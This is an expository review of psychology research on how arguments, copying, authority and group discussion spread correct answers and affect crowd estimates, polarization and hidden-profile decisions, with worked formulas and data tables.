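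The right answer spread even when very few students had it at the start, such as 2 out of 14 in one class and 3 out of 24 in another. Just before the discussion, students with a wrong answer most often rated their confidence 10 out of 10. In one class, nobody had the right answer at the start of the discussion or at the end. By contrast, some of the smaller groups in earlier sections found an answer that no member had started with.

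Students in the larger classes had at most eight neighbours each and could not talk to everyone, so some must have passed on an answer they had just learned. But students who spoke also conveyed confidence, which the silent students could hardly do. Comparing the two groups therefore shows that talking spreads the answer, though it does not prove that the arguments were responsible.

### Passing on a printed argument

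In the next study, Claidière and colleagues recruited 423 people online and used only printed arguments. Thirty people answered the Paul and Linda puzzle and wrote an argument for their answer. The researchers randomly picked four complete arguments for the right answer, and each one started a chain. They showed one of these arguments to each person in the next generation, who had already answered the puzzle and could now change their answer. Those people then wrote their own arguments, and the researchers again picked one for each chain. They continued for eight generations, always choosing a complete argument by someone who had started with the usual wrong answer.

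At each step, roughly 50 to 60 percent of the people who had started with that wrong answer switched to the right one. About 40 percent both switched and wrote a complete argument of their own. Neither rate fell over the generations, so the arguments were as convincing at the end of the chains as at the beginning.

One reason is that people seem to have rebuilt the argument from their own understanding instead of memorising it. Many of them changed the wording, and some wrote a fuller version than the one they had read. In a further experiment with 295 people, about half read an incomplete argument, such as one saying only that Linda's marital status didn't matter. It persuaded 22 percent of those who had been wrong, compared with 50 percent for a complete argument. But of the 26 people it persuaded, 18 went on to write a complete argument. (These 26 may have been better reasoners than most,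 since they had to fill in the missing steps themselves.)

The chains would have been much more likely to break if the researchers had not chosen a good argument at every step. If each person told only one other, everyone started out wrong, and 40 percent of listeners could pass the argument on, the chance of it surviving seven steps would be 0.4^7, or less than 1 percent.

An argument does better if people hear it from several others. Claidière and colleagues simulated a population in which 10 percent of each new generation find the right argument alone. Everyone else hears N arguments from the previous generation. If at least one is correct, the listener understands it and can pass it on with probability T. Nobody who has the right argument ever gives it up. The share of people with the right argument, p, then settles where

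p = 0.1 + 0.9 × T × [1 − (1 − p)^N].

The expression in square brackets is the chance of hearing at least one correct argument. When T is 0.4, as in the chains, p settles at 16 percent if people hear one argument and 37 percent if they hear three. It cannot exceed 46 percent however many they hear, because in the model some people do not follow the argument even after repeated hearings. When T is 0.9, p reaches 53 percent with one argument. If every listener followed the argument, it would eventually reach everybody.

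Discussion worked much better than print, probably because people could have their objections answered. In the classrooms, the discussions eventually persuaded nearly everyone.

### Majorities and authorities

To test conformity, Claidière and colleagues told people how 50 earlier participants had answered the Paul and Linda puzzle. Some learned that 45 had given the right answer and 5 the usual wrong one, and others learned the reverse. Half of the participants also read an argument for each answer.

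None of the people who started with the usual wrong answer and saw only how many others agreed or disagreed with them changed their minds, even when they learned that 90 percent disagreed. Among those who also read the arguments, 62 percent switched when the majority was right and 47 percent when it was wrong. This 15-point difference could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. It was likely to detect only a very large one, such as a rise from 47 to 81 percent.

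Seeing the right answer without an argument had no effect here, so the printed arguments in the earlier experiments probably did more than prompt people to check the answer. However, reading that 45 strangers chose an answer may be less persuasive than hearing 45 people give it.

Authority had a much larger effect. In the last study, the researchers told people the correct answer without an argument, and 39 percent of those who had started with the usual wrong answer accepted it. When the researchers added an argument, 78 percent did. An argument from an ordinary participant had persuaded about half of a similar sample. A good argument may therefore be considerably more persuasive when it comes from an authority, although the two figures come from separate experiments.

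But people who relied on authority had trouble passing the answer on. Only 7 of the 22 who accepted the bare answer could give a complete argument for it, compared with 25 of the 40 who had also read an argument. None of the 22 mentioned that the researchers had told them the answer. When Claidière and colleagues showed some of the faulty arguments to 35 new people who had got the puzzle wrong, only one reached the right answer and gave a sound justification. They also gave 28 people the argument that "the experimenters told us that was the right answer". Four changed their minds, and only one of those four repeated the appeal to authority.

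Claidière and colleagues conclude that argument seems to be necessary and sufficient for spreading some counterintuitive beliefs. "Necessary" is too strong, because seven people worked out the argument for themselves after an authority had given them the answer. A teacher or a textbook can also reach thousands of people directly, so a belief could spread widely even if none of those people convinced anyone else.

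### Copying the answer without the method

In other experiments, correct answers have spread without any argument. In *Analytical reasoning task reveals limits of social learning in networks*, Rahwan, Krasnoshtan and colleagues (2014) seated 100 people at computers in five sessions of 20. In four sessions, each person could see the answers of certain others, called neighbours, and who was connected to whom differed between sessions. In one, everybody saw everybody else's answers, and in another, a few people had many more neighbours than the rest. In the fifth, nobody saw anyone else's answers.

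Participants answered three questions, five times each, and earned money for every correct response. One was the bat-and-ball problem. Another asked when a patch of lily pads covers half a lake if it doubles in size every day and covers the whole lake in 48 days. The answer is 47 days, since the patch doubles on the last day, but 24 is tempting. The third asked how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. Each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, so 100 machines also need 5 minutes.

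People first answered each question alone, then saw their network neighbours' answers before each new attempt. In three of the four networks, correct answers spread, and people improved more than those who saw no answers. The exception was a network of tight clusters, possibly because it had too few links between clusters. But on the next question, people in every network went back to the intuitive answer about as often as those who worked alone. Rahwan and colleagues call this an "unreflective copying bias". In University of Oregon's *Brain Drain*, the researchers say that copying lets a society do well even though its members still prefer intuition.

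Failing the next question may be weak evidence that people hadn't understood the previous one. The students in Neuchâtel, whose groups had argued about Paul and Linda, later solved new problems with the same logical structure. But Rahwan and colleagues gave people three problems with different solutions, so the only lesson that applied to all three was to distrust the first answer that comes to mind. Someone could fully understand why the lake is half covered on day 47 and still get the widget problem wrong.

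It is also unclear why correct answers spread in these networks but hardly at all in the silent classrooms in Lyon. The payments may have given people a reason to check their neighbours' answers. The type of answer may matter too, because a person who sees "47" can confirm it by doubling the patch once, whereas a bare "yes" to the Paul and Linda puzzle doesn't show why it is correct.

Copying can even help people understand, if it shows them examples they would not have found alone. In *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort* (Derex and Boyd, 2018), people had 40 attempts to open a series of virtual safes by putting four keys in the order set by a hidden rule. Some worked alone, while others worked in groups of four and saw one another's successful combinations, without talking, for the first 30 attempts.

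When the rule was easy, people working alone were more likely than not to know it after three successes. People in groups needed seven to reach the same odds while everyone was still searching, and about 23 if a member who had found the rule kept supplying solutions. They apparently thought less about each success. But when the rule was harder, only 3 of the 40 people working alone discovered it, compared with about a third of those in groups. Most people working alone had seen too few successes to learn from.

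### Longer arguments and beliefs held on trust

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett (1932) had people pass a longer argument along a chain, and it lost nearly all its content after a few people. Claidière and colleagues point out that his participants had no particular interest in the argument and only had to memorise it, whereas theirs had to convince somebody. This is a reasonable explanation, but the arguments also differed in length, so we can't tell from the two experiments whether a long argument would survive if people cared about it.

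Arguments that depend on trust are harder still to pass on. If someone learns from a reliable stranger which of two squiggly lines is longer, her best argument is the stranger's record of being right. Yet in experiments in the United States and Japan, most people who had changed their minds because of the stranger's record did not mention it when they tried to persuade someone else. People were also less convinced by a description of the record than by seeing it first-hand.

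However, people can sometimes build up knowledge without arguments. *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation* reports two large experiments in which people sorted items into categories and passed only their decisions to the next generation. Information still accumulated over the generations. This probably works best when people's first guesses are more often right than wrong, which is not the case for the counterintuitive puzzles.

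Claidière and colleagues grant that most people have to accept scientific theories on trust, because they cannot check the measurements or follow the mathematics. Their explanation therefore fits scientists much better than the public. Mathematicians quickly accepted Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem because they could check the proof, even though it disproved beliefs on which some of the most eminent among them had staked their careers.

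The public's views may therefore depend more on whom people trust than on how well they reason. Levy (2017), in *Due deference to denialism*, observes that people who reject the scientific consensus on climate change or evolution often seem no less informed or rational than most of those who accept it. He suggests that the two groups defer to different people, partly because they judge who is competent and well-meaning by cues that become tied to politics.

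Argument can also spread false ideas. According to *Counterintuitive Pseudoscience Propagates by Exploiting the Mind's Communication Evaluation Mechanisms*, people may endorse pseudoscience because an apparent authority supports it or because someone gives them a reasoned argument. Most people find it harder to test a bad argument about medicine than one about the price of the ball in the bat-and-ball problem.

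## Does debate in small groups improve the wisdom of crowds?

People can often reach a good estimate without discussion by combining many separate guesses, an effect researchers call the wisdom of crowds. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton analysed a competition to guess the weight of an ox. According to Delaware Public Media, the ox weighed 1,198 pounds, and the median guess (the middle one when ranked by size) was off by only 9 pounds. Discussion is therefore worthwhile on such questions only if it produces better estimates than simple averaging.

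### Why averaging works

Some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. An exact formula describes how much this helps:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the guesses − variance of the guesses

The variance is the average squared distance between the guesses and their average. Suppose three people guess 200, 260 and 420, and the truth is 300. Their errors are −100, −40 and +120, and the squares of these average 8,667. The average guess is 293.3, and the variance is 8,622. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error leaves about 44, which is the square of 6.7. The average guess is off by 6.7, while the best individual guess is off by 40.

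To prove the formula, we can write each person's error as the difference between their guess and the average guess, plus the difference between the average guess and the truth. We then square this sum and average it over everyone. The terms that multiply one difference by the other cancel out, because differences from an average always add up to zero.

Discussion makes the crowd's average worse only if it moves that average away from the truth, so reducing disagreement isn't harmful in itself. If all three people moved to 293.3, the variance would fall to zero, their average squared error would fall by the same amount, and the crowd would still be off by 6.7. If all three instead adopted the guess of 420, the crowd would be off by 120.

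The better reason to expect debate to do harm is that people who influence one another tend to make the same mistakes. If 100 people's errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the expected squared error of their average is a hundredth of one person's. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.2, it is about a fifth of one person's (0.2 + 0.8/100), so the average of 100 people is about as accurate as the average of five independent ones.

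### Seeing other people's numbers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how much social influence it takes to harm the wisdom of crowds. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked each group six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and could not talk to each other. They gave five successive estimates for each question and earned money for every estimate close to the truth. On two questions, they saw nobody else's answers. On two others, they saw the group's average after each round, and on the last two, they saw everyone's answers.

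Many students got the order of magnitude wrong, which makes an ordinary average useless. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the average first guess was 2,644 because a few people guessed enormous numbers. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean, which gives enormous guesses less weight by averaging the logarithms. The geometric mean of the first guesses was 132.

When students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the crowd's error did not change significantly. The true answer tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of guesses, and the students became more confident. A government that consulted 12 advisers who had seen each other's answers might be reassured by their close agreement, even if the right number lay outside their range. Agreement is better evidence when people reach it separately. Pfänder, De Courson and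 Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, use simulations to argue that people can often infer accuracy from agreement, but they assume that the estimates are independent and unbiased.

The title of the paper by Lorenz and colleagues suggests more harm than they found. The crowd's error fell slightly, and since the variance dropped a lot, the formula implies that individual students became more accurate on average. The main harm was that the students disagreed less, so there was less warning that the crowd might be wrong. The students exchanged only numbers, so the experiment can't show what happens when people give reasons.

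### The crowd in Buenos Aires

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, report a 2015 experiment that let 5,180 people in the audience of a TEDx event in Buenos Aires discuss questions in small groups. A speaker on stage first asked eight general-knowledge questions, and everyone had 20 seconds to write down an answer to each. The audience then formed groups of five, and a sixth person recorded each group's answers without taking part. The speaker repeated four of the questions, and the groups had one minute to agree on an answer to each. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions alone again.

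The groups discussed four questions: how many goals were scored in the 2010 football World Cup (145), how many times the word "alegría" occurs in a well-known song (21), what the numbers on a roulette wheel add up to (666), and what a barrel of oil cost in 1970 ($1.80). Many groups had incomplete answer sheets, so the main analysis covers only 280 groups, or 1,400 people.

A single group's answer was no more accurate than the average of five people's first guesses, and the average of two groups' answers was no more accurate than that of ten people's first guesses. But the average of three groups' answers was more accurate than the average of their 15 members' first guesses. The average of four groups' answers had 49 percent less error than the average of all 1,400 first guesses. The researchers repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 100 students in 20 groups. The average of four of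 these groups' answers was also more accurate than the average first guess of the whole original crowd of 5,180.

Twenty people can beat 1,400 because averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. The average first guess for the World Cup was about 108 goals, which is 37 too few, and averaging the guesses of a million similar people would still give about 108. On all four questions, the groups' answers had less of this shared bias than the average of their members' first guesses.

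The groups also stayed independent of one another. After the discussion, members of the same group gave more similar answers, but the averages of different groups were further apart. People in the same group were therefore making the same mistakes, as researchers had feared, but different groups were likely to make different ones. When Navajas and colleagues averaged the final answers of people who each came from a different group, the error was 26 percent lower than when they averaged the answers of people who had talked to one another. Averaging the answers of five people from five different groups was enough to beat the average of everyone's first guesses.

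Answering a second time did little by itself to improve accuracy. On the four questions that nobody had discussed, averaging the second answers instead of the first reduced the error by less than 3 percent.

### Arguments, confidence or outliers?

A group could improve on its members' average if somebody gives a good reason for a different answer, if the others defer to whoever sounds most confident, or if they agree to ignore a wild guess.

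Navajas and colleagues compared the groups' real answers with the answers that seven simple rules would have produced from the members' first guesses. One rule took the plain average. Some reduced the influence of outliers, for example by taking the median, and others gave more weight to people who had reported high confidence or who later changed their answers least. The groups' real answers were more accurate than those from any of the rules.

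This counts against the idea that the groups were only discarding outliers. It is weaker evidence against a role for confidence, because the rules used the confidence ratings people wrote down at the start, and someone may sound much surer in conversation than on paper. The groups may also have used a mixture of rules.

The 100 students in the laboratory rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much each of several procedures had helped their group agree. They gave the highest rating, 7.7, to sharing arguments and reasoning together, and the next highest, 6.3, to following the people who expressed most confidence aloud. Discarding the estimates furthest from the average scored a little over 5, and averaging scored between 3.5 and 5, depending on the question. These ratings support the argument explanation, but people may prefer to remember reasoning together rather than giving in to someone confident.

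Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, provide better evidence because they recorded the discussions. They distinguish two ways of reaching an answer. Suppose four people estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower at 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres. They could drop the extremes and average the other two, which gives 350. Or they could put their first guesses aside and reason that the tower is about as tall as a 100-storey building, with 3.5 metres to a storey, which also gives 350. (The true height is 324.) The second method, called Fermi estimation, breaks a question into parts that people can estimate more easily.

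In the first study, 500 people in groups of four discussed questions by text chat, with five minutes for each question. The groups' answers had about 39 percent less error than the averages of their members' first guesses. Ten people then read the conversations and rated how much each group had combined its members' guesses and how much it had used Fermi estimation. Groups that relied more on Fermi estimation were more accurate, although their first guesses had been no better than those of other groups. The correlation between Fermi estimation and error was only −0.20, so most of the variation in accuracy had other causes. Confident members did not send more messages, though their messages may have influenced the group more.

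In the second study, the researchers tested cause and effect by telling 30 groups to break the questions into parts and another 30 to share their guesses and combine them however they liked. The first 30 groups made smaller errors, but the difference was modest and only just statistically significant. No groups discussed the questions without instructions, so the study can't show whether telling groups to break questions into parts improves on what they would do anyway.

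In the third study, 80 people used Fermi estimation in groups and another 80 used it alone, writing out their calculations. Both improved, but those in groups improved more. This comparison has a weakness too, because people in groups also heard three other people's estimates. Separating the benefit of reasoning together from the benefit of averaging would require comparing each group's answer with the average answer of four people who did the calculation alone.

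On present evidence, arguments explain more of the gain than discarding outliers does, and confidence probably contributes too. The argument explanation also fits the questions asked in Buenos Aires. Someone who knows that roulette numbers run from 0 to 36 can add them up, and someone who knows that a World Cup has 64 matches can estimate the total goals by assuming two or three per match. These questions fall between those that people can only guess at and those like the bat-and-ball puzzle, where a group member can prove the answer.

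Small groups have also beaten larger crowds in studies other than the one held in a theatre. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues cite examples including a study of forecasting by Dezecache and colleagues (2022) and one of checking politicians' claims by Espina Mairal and colleagues (2024).

### When discussion moves the average the wrong way

Other experiments have found that discussion makes the average worse about as often as it makes it better. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, explain this with a simple model in which one member has more influence than the rest. If that member's guess is H, the others' average is L, and the member's share of the influence is C, the group's new average is

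C × H + (1 − C) × L.

Suppose five people guess 50, 60, 70, 80 and 240, which average 100. If the person who guessed 60 talks the most and gets 40 percent of the influence instead of 20, the average falls to 90. The error then drops from 20 to 10 if the true value is 80, but rises from 50 to 60 if it is 150.

If talkative people know no more than anyone else, the talker is equally likely to hold any of the group's guesses. Discussion will then usually help when more than half the guesses are on the same side of the average as the truth. Four of the five guesses are on that side when the truth is 80, but only one is when the truth is 150. This rule can fail if the talker's guess is so extreme that the group moves past the truth, but people seldom move that far.

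The researchers tested this on 4,000 people recruited online, in groups of 20. Half the groups discussed a question in a text chat for three minutes. In the other half, members only saw one another's estimates, over several rounds. The questions ranged from gun violence in Chicago to the price of a Picasso. They also applied the same analysis to data from earlier experiments. The table shows how often the group's average became more accurate.

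| Type of exchange | Most guesses on the truth's side of the average | Most guesses on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion, new experiment | 69% | 40% |
| Numbers only, new experiment | 49% | 44% |
| Discussion, earlier data | 66% | 36% |
| Numbers only, earlier data | 63% | 58% |

Groups also improved more often when their most talkative member's initial estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the correct answer. Talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones, so whether this happened was largely luck. In the earlier experiments, the majority of guesses were on the same side of the average as the correct answer in 63 percent of cases and on the opposite side in only 29 percent. This made discussion look better than it would have with a different choice of questions.

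When people exchange numbers without talking, the result depends instead on who revises their estimates least. Becker and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola in which people saw only the estimates of their contacts in a network. When everyone had equally many contacts, the average moved towards the truth because the more accurate people revised their answers less. When everyone watched one central person, the average moved towards that person's guess, whether or not that made it more accurate. In Becker and colleagues' new experiment, groups that exchanged numbers improved only 45 percent of the time, and they did better when the accurate members revised less. For the same reason, discussion should help more when the people who know most are also the most confident.

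*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) presents a model in which whether social influence helps depends on how accurate and diverse the first guesses are. In simulations for *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (2018), averaging did better than discussion when the members were about equally skilled.

However, the rule about the majority of guesses does not fit the World Cup question in Buenos Aires. Half the people there guessed 81 goals or fewer, the average was 108, and the truth was 145. Most guesses were therefore below the average, while the truth was above it, yet the groups' answers were less biased. A person who can work out an answer may persuade four others at the same table more easily than 19 strangers in a busy chat, but this is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in many other ways.

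### Discussion in a large room

*Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (Mercier and Claidière, 2021) tested much larger groups at a science festival held in 11 French towns. The 1,958 participants sat in 33 groups, averaging nearly 60 people each. They followed much the same procedure as the Lyon classes that were allowed to talk, with ten minutes of discussion. The right answers to the two logic puzzles again spread quickly. A majority had the right answer in only 2 of 13 groups before discussion and in all 13 afterwards.

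Ten other groups worked on questions of fact, and the results differed by question. Six groups estimated the number of elevators in the Empire State Building, which has 73. Nearly everyone guessed too low at first. People raised their estimates during the discussion, and the average improved in all six groups. The typical person's error fell from 55 elevators to 48.

The other four groups answered the World Cup question. The typical person's error nearly halved, from 96 to 52, but the average improved in two groups and got worse in the other two. The formula for averaging explains how individual errors can shrink without the average improving. People with extreme guesses moved towards the rest, which reduced both the variance and the individual errors but left the average about as far from the truth as before.

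Mercier and Claidière argue that people were following arguments, because their answers moved much more towards the right answer than towards their group's starting average. On the World Cup question, answers moved about 36 goals closer to the truth and hardly any closer to that average. But the experiment had only two factual questions and ten groups, so it can't show how often discussion improves a large crowd's average.

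### When to let people talk first

The majority rule of Becker and colleagues is hard to use because you would already need to know a good deal about the answer to tell which side of the average the truth is on. It is easier to judge whether people have anything useful to tell one another.

Letting people talk is worthwhile if they can give reasons that others can check, or can break the question into parts. The best-supported method is to divide them into several small groups, keep the groups apart, and average the groups' answers. If people have only hunches, as most would about the auction price of an unfamiliar drawing, it is safer to average their separate guesses, or to take the median if a few guesses are enormous.

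In either case, everyone should write down a private estimate first. The organiser can then see how much people disagreed before the discussion and, if similar questions come up regularly, check later whether discussion has been helping. The case for talking is weaker when there are only enough people for one group. Single groups did no better than averaging after one minute in Buenos Aires, but they did better in the later chat study, where they had five minutes. Becker and colleagues also recommend that everyone contribute equally, although they did not test this.

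Children seem to follow a similar rule. In *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* (Richardson and Keil, 2022), adults and children aged 7 to 10 heard about a boy called Jack who could ask five people for help with a question. The five could either discuss it and give him one answer or each answer alone. Some questions needed reasoning, such as a small Sudoku puzzle, while others asked what most people like, such as the world's favourite fruit.

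Participants rated the two options from 1 (definitely answering alone) to 4 (definitely talking together). For the reasoning questions, the average was 3.1 among the younger children, 3.2 among the older ones and 3.5 among adults. For the popularity questions, the older children and adults preferred separate answers, with averages of 1.9 and 1.8, while the younger children had no clear preference. In a second experiment, all age groups preferred a discussion among five people for the reasoning questions, even when the alternative was to ask 50 people separately.

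These results are compatible with the finding by Mercier and colleagues that adults greatly underestimate how much discussion improves reasoning. To choose discussion correctly, a person only had to recognise that Jack's helpers would be more useful together than apart, not how large the advantage would be.

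## When does discussion fail or make a group worse?

Discussion helps most when members disagree and one of them can show the others why an answer is right. Many groups meet neither condition. The members of a party branch may agree before their meeting starts, and a jury has no way to prove how much money an injured person should receive. In such groups, discussion may fail to improve people's judgment or may make it worse.

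### Groups that already agree

In a 1961 master's thesis, the psychologist James Stoner described a "risky shift", in which groups chose riskier options than their members had chosen alone. According to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization*, later studies supported the basic finding but not the idea that groups always become riskier. Psychologists now use the term group polarization for when a like-minded group ends a discussion with a more extreme version of the view it began with. A cautious group can therefore become more cautious.

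Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 people in Colorado to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, talked among themselves, as did people from the mostly conservative Colorado Springs. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that the opinions they gave anonymously also became more extreme and more alike, so they weren't just performing for one another.

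A more extreme view is not necessarily worse, but because the two cities moved in opposite directions, at most one of them can have moved closer to the right answer on any question that has one. The sample was also small, and it gave far fewer independent results than the number of people in it.

One explanation, persuasive arguments theory, is that members of a like-minded group mostly hear new reasons for their own side. Stasser and Titus (1985) give an abstract example in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, adapted here to a proposed tram line. Suppose there are seven equally good reasons to build it and four not to. Ines, Joe and Kim all know the four reasons against it and the same four reasons for it. Each also knows another reason for it that the others haven't heard. Before they talk, each knows five reasons for the tram and four against. After they share everything,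 each knows seven for and four against, so all three favour the tram more strongly.

Nothing has gone wrong in this example, because the three have learned something relevant. Discussion goes wrong when the reasons people bring are a one-sided sample of those that exist. If Ines, Joe and Kim had read only leaflets in favour of the tram, they would leave just as convinced, however good the case against it was.

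The rival explanation is social comparison. Someone who thinks of herself as a keen environmentalist may discover that the others are just as keen, and then take a stronger position to stand out again, even if no one has given her a reason for it.

The two explanations make different predictions about a group split into two opposed camps. If people compare themselves with their own side, each camp should become more extreme and the gap should widen. If they respond to arguments, the gap should narrow, because each camp will hear mostly new arguments from the other. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates in which the gap narrowed greatly. It narrowed less on popular topics, presumably because people had already heard the other side's arguments. The groups also polarized in the usual way, but this effect was small by comparison.

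Psychologists kept arguing about whether social comparison plays any part in polarization. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* maintains that arguments are enough to explain it. Sanders and Baron (1977) disagreed, holding that comparison makes people want to shift and that arguments make it easier for them. In 1986, Isenberg's meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier studies, confirmed that polarization is real. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* cites it for the conclusion that both explanations have held up.

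People may also become more extreme by repeating themselves. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often members of a group talked about an issue and how often they heard the others talk about it. Repeatedly expressing a view made people's attitudes more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members used one another's arguments. This suggests that people who agree can become more extreme when they meet, even if nobody says anything new.

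### Groups with both sides present

Hugo Mercier and the political scientist Hélène Landemore argue in *Reasoning Is for Arguing* (2012) that groups rarely polarize unless their members already agree or keep their disagreements to themselves. The best-known attempt to avoid polarization is the deliberative poll. Organizers invite a sample of the public with mixed opinions, give everyone a balanced briefing, and have them discuss the issue in small moderated groups. Mercier and Landemore cite several studies in which such groups did not polarize, and some in which members' views moved closer together. Organizers have reported good results even with Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland.

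Hansen (2003) followed the same people as they discussed a political issue in two settings. Participants received new information about the issue and first discussed it with family and friends, when they mainly learned facts that supported the opinion they already had. Later, at a deliberative weekend where they met people who disagreed, they learned more of the facts that supported the other side.

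A deliberative poll includes both a briefing and a discussion, so the briefing alone might explain its effects. When some researchers gave a control group the same information without any discussion, its members changed their views much less, or not at all. The discussion therefore seems to matter, although people who expect to defend their opinions may also read the briefing more carefully.

It is harder to show that the participants' views improved. Mercier and Landemore accept that the comparisons with control groups show only that views changed. Their evidence of improvement comes partly from observers, including experts, who generally thought that participants ended up better informed. This is weaker evidence than a right answer to a puzzle, because observers may simply approve of a calm and moderate discussion, and moderate views can be as mistaken as extreme ones.

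For ordinary meetings, Mercier and Landemore suggest voting before the discussion and skipping it if everyone agrees, which saves effort and avoids the risk of polarization. This seems too hasty when members know different facts, because their agreement may rest on the little that each of them knows. Mercier and Landemore also suggest appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. This may not work as well as real disagreement because, according to the argumentative theory, people find arguments most easily for what they believe.

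### Errors that most members share

A group can disagree and still go wrong if most of its members make the same mistake. If each member has a 40 percent chance of being right and the group follows the majority, a group of five will be right 32 percent of the time and a group of eleven 25 percent. Adding people therefore makes the decision worse on any question that most people get wrong.

Majority rule has a similar effect on prejudice. Suppose jurors are ten percentage points more likely to vote guilty when they dislike a defendant's looks, and a jury of eleven follows its initial majority. The table shows how often each juror and the jury as a whole would convict.

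| Evidence against the defendant | Juror, no bias | Juror, biased | Jury, no bias | Jury, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 20% | Under 0.1% | 1% |
| Evenly balanced | 50% | 60% | 50% | 75% |

The jury almost eliminates the effect of the bias when the evidence is weak, but increases that effect from 10 points to 25 when the evidence is evenly balanced.

We should therefore not expect a general answer to whether groups are more biased than individuals. In *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) reviewed studies of 15 kinds of bias and found no clear pattern. Groups were more biased than individuals somewhat more often than they were less biased. For example, groups gave more weight to sunk costs, meaning money already spent that can't be recovered, but showed slightly less hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that it had been predictable. The evidence was thin,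 with fewer than 30 studies in all and only one for each of seven biases.

Groups committed the conjunction fallacy, a common error about probability, more often than individuals when individuals committed it often, and less often when individuals committed it rarely. This is roughly what we would expect if groups decided by majority rule. Kerr and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the group's size, its members' initial opinions and the kind of bias, but most of all on how the group turns opinions into a decision.

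Proof doesn't always protect a group from error either, because a member can prove something to the others only from premises they accept. Kerr and colleagues give the example of Galileo's inquisitors, who took it for granted that everything revolves around the earth. By that standard Galileo was plainly wrong, even though he could point to moons circling Jupiter. If a group shares a mistaken standard, a single member who knows how to apply it may talk the others out of the right answer.

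Two experiments in *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment* tested majority rule on problems where people had to judge probabilities from evidence. Majority rule combined people's information well on some problems but failed to reduce their bias on the most difficult ones.

Voting can't correct an error that most members share, so somebody has to give the others a reason to drop it. This happens even with questions that are hard to settle by proof. In a study by Sniezek and Henry (1989), which Mercier and Landemore describe, people estimated how many Americans die of various causes, first alone and then in groups of three. The groups were more accurate, and nearly a third of them did better than their best member. Many of the more accurate estimates fell outside the range of the members' first guesses, so neither voting nor averaging could have produced them. Groups did best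 when their members started with more varied opinions.

### Facts that only one member knows

A decision is a hidden profile if the best option becomes clear only when members combine facts that each of them holds alone. The tram line decision could become one if the same seven reasons for it and four against were distributed differently among the members.

| Member | Reasons for the tram | Reasons against it |
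|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Joe | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Kim | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| All three together | 1 to 7 | 1 to 4 |

Each of them now counts three reasons for the tram and four against, and so opposes it. If they told one another everything, they would count seven reasons for it and four against, and change their minds.

The members probably won't tell one another everything. Suppose each member has a 30 percent chance of mentioning each reason they know. A reason that only Ines knows then has a 30 percent chance of coming up, while a reason that all three know has a 66 percent chance (1 − 0.7³), because it is missed only if all three leave it out. On average, the group will hear 2.6 of the four reasons against the tram and only 2.5 of the seven reasons for it.

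Joe and Kim know four reasons for the tram that Ines doesn't. She would hear 1.2 of them on average, which would bring her count to 4.2 for and 4 against. But people are also more likely to mention reasons that support their current opinion. If that made Joe and Kim half as likely to bring up reasons for the tram, Ines would hear only 0.6 new ones on average and would still oppose it, with 3.6 reasons for and 4 against. Stasser and Titus argue that real discussions are biased both towards facts that everyone knows and towards facts that support what members already prefer.

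In one experiment, students at Miami University met in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, while each of the others had four good and four bad. In some groups, every student read all the facts. In the rest, each student read only two of the best candidate's good points but all four of his bad ones, although the group together had every fact. The researchers collected the descriptions before the discussion, so students had to rely on memory. They also warned everyone that other members might have different information.

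| Facts before the discussion | Students preferring the best candidate before | Students preferring him after | Groups choosing him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has all of them | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Split, with most students leaning towards one rival | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Split, with students divided between two rivals | 21% | 17% | 12% |

When the facts were split among group members, only 7 of 38 groups chose the best candidate, and discussion did not make him more popular. Students in these groups also did not remember more of the bad points of the candidate they had chosen, though others in the group could have told them about several. They did remember more of his good points, but they had already read most of those themselves.

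Stasser and Titus expected students divided between two rivals to exchange more facts and so do better. In the table, those students did slightly worse, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

A long discussion may feel thorough but not improve a group's decision if members mostly repeat what everyone already knows. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Members spent more of their discussion on facts they all knew, but their chance of choosing correctly depended only on how many facts they discussed that only one member had known beforehand.

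Researchers have tried several remedies, including having members act as advocates for the options. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues compared this procedure with free discussion. Groups that used the procedure discussed more facts, including more that only one member knew. It might help because it gives someone a reason to look for the good points of an option that nobody prefers.

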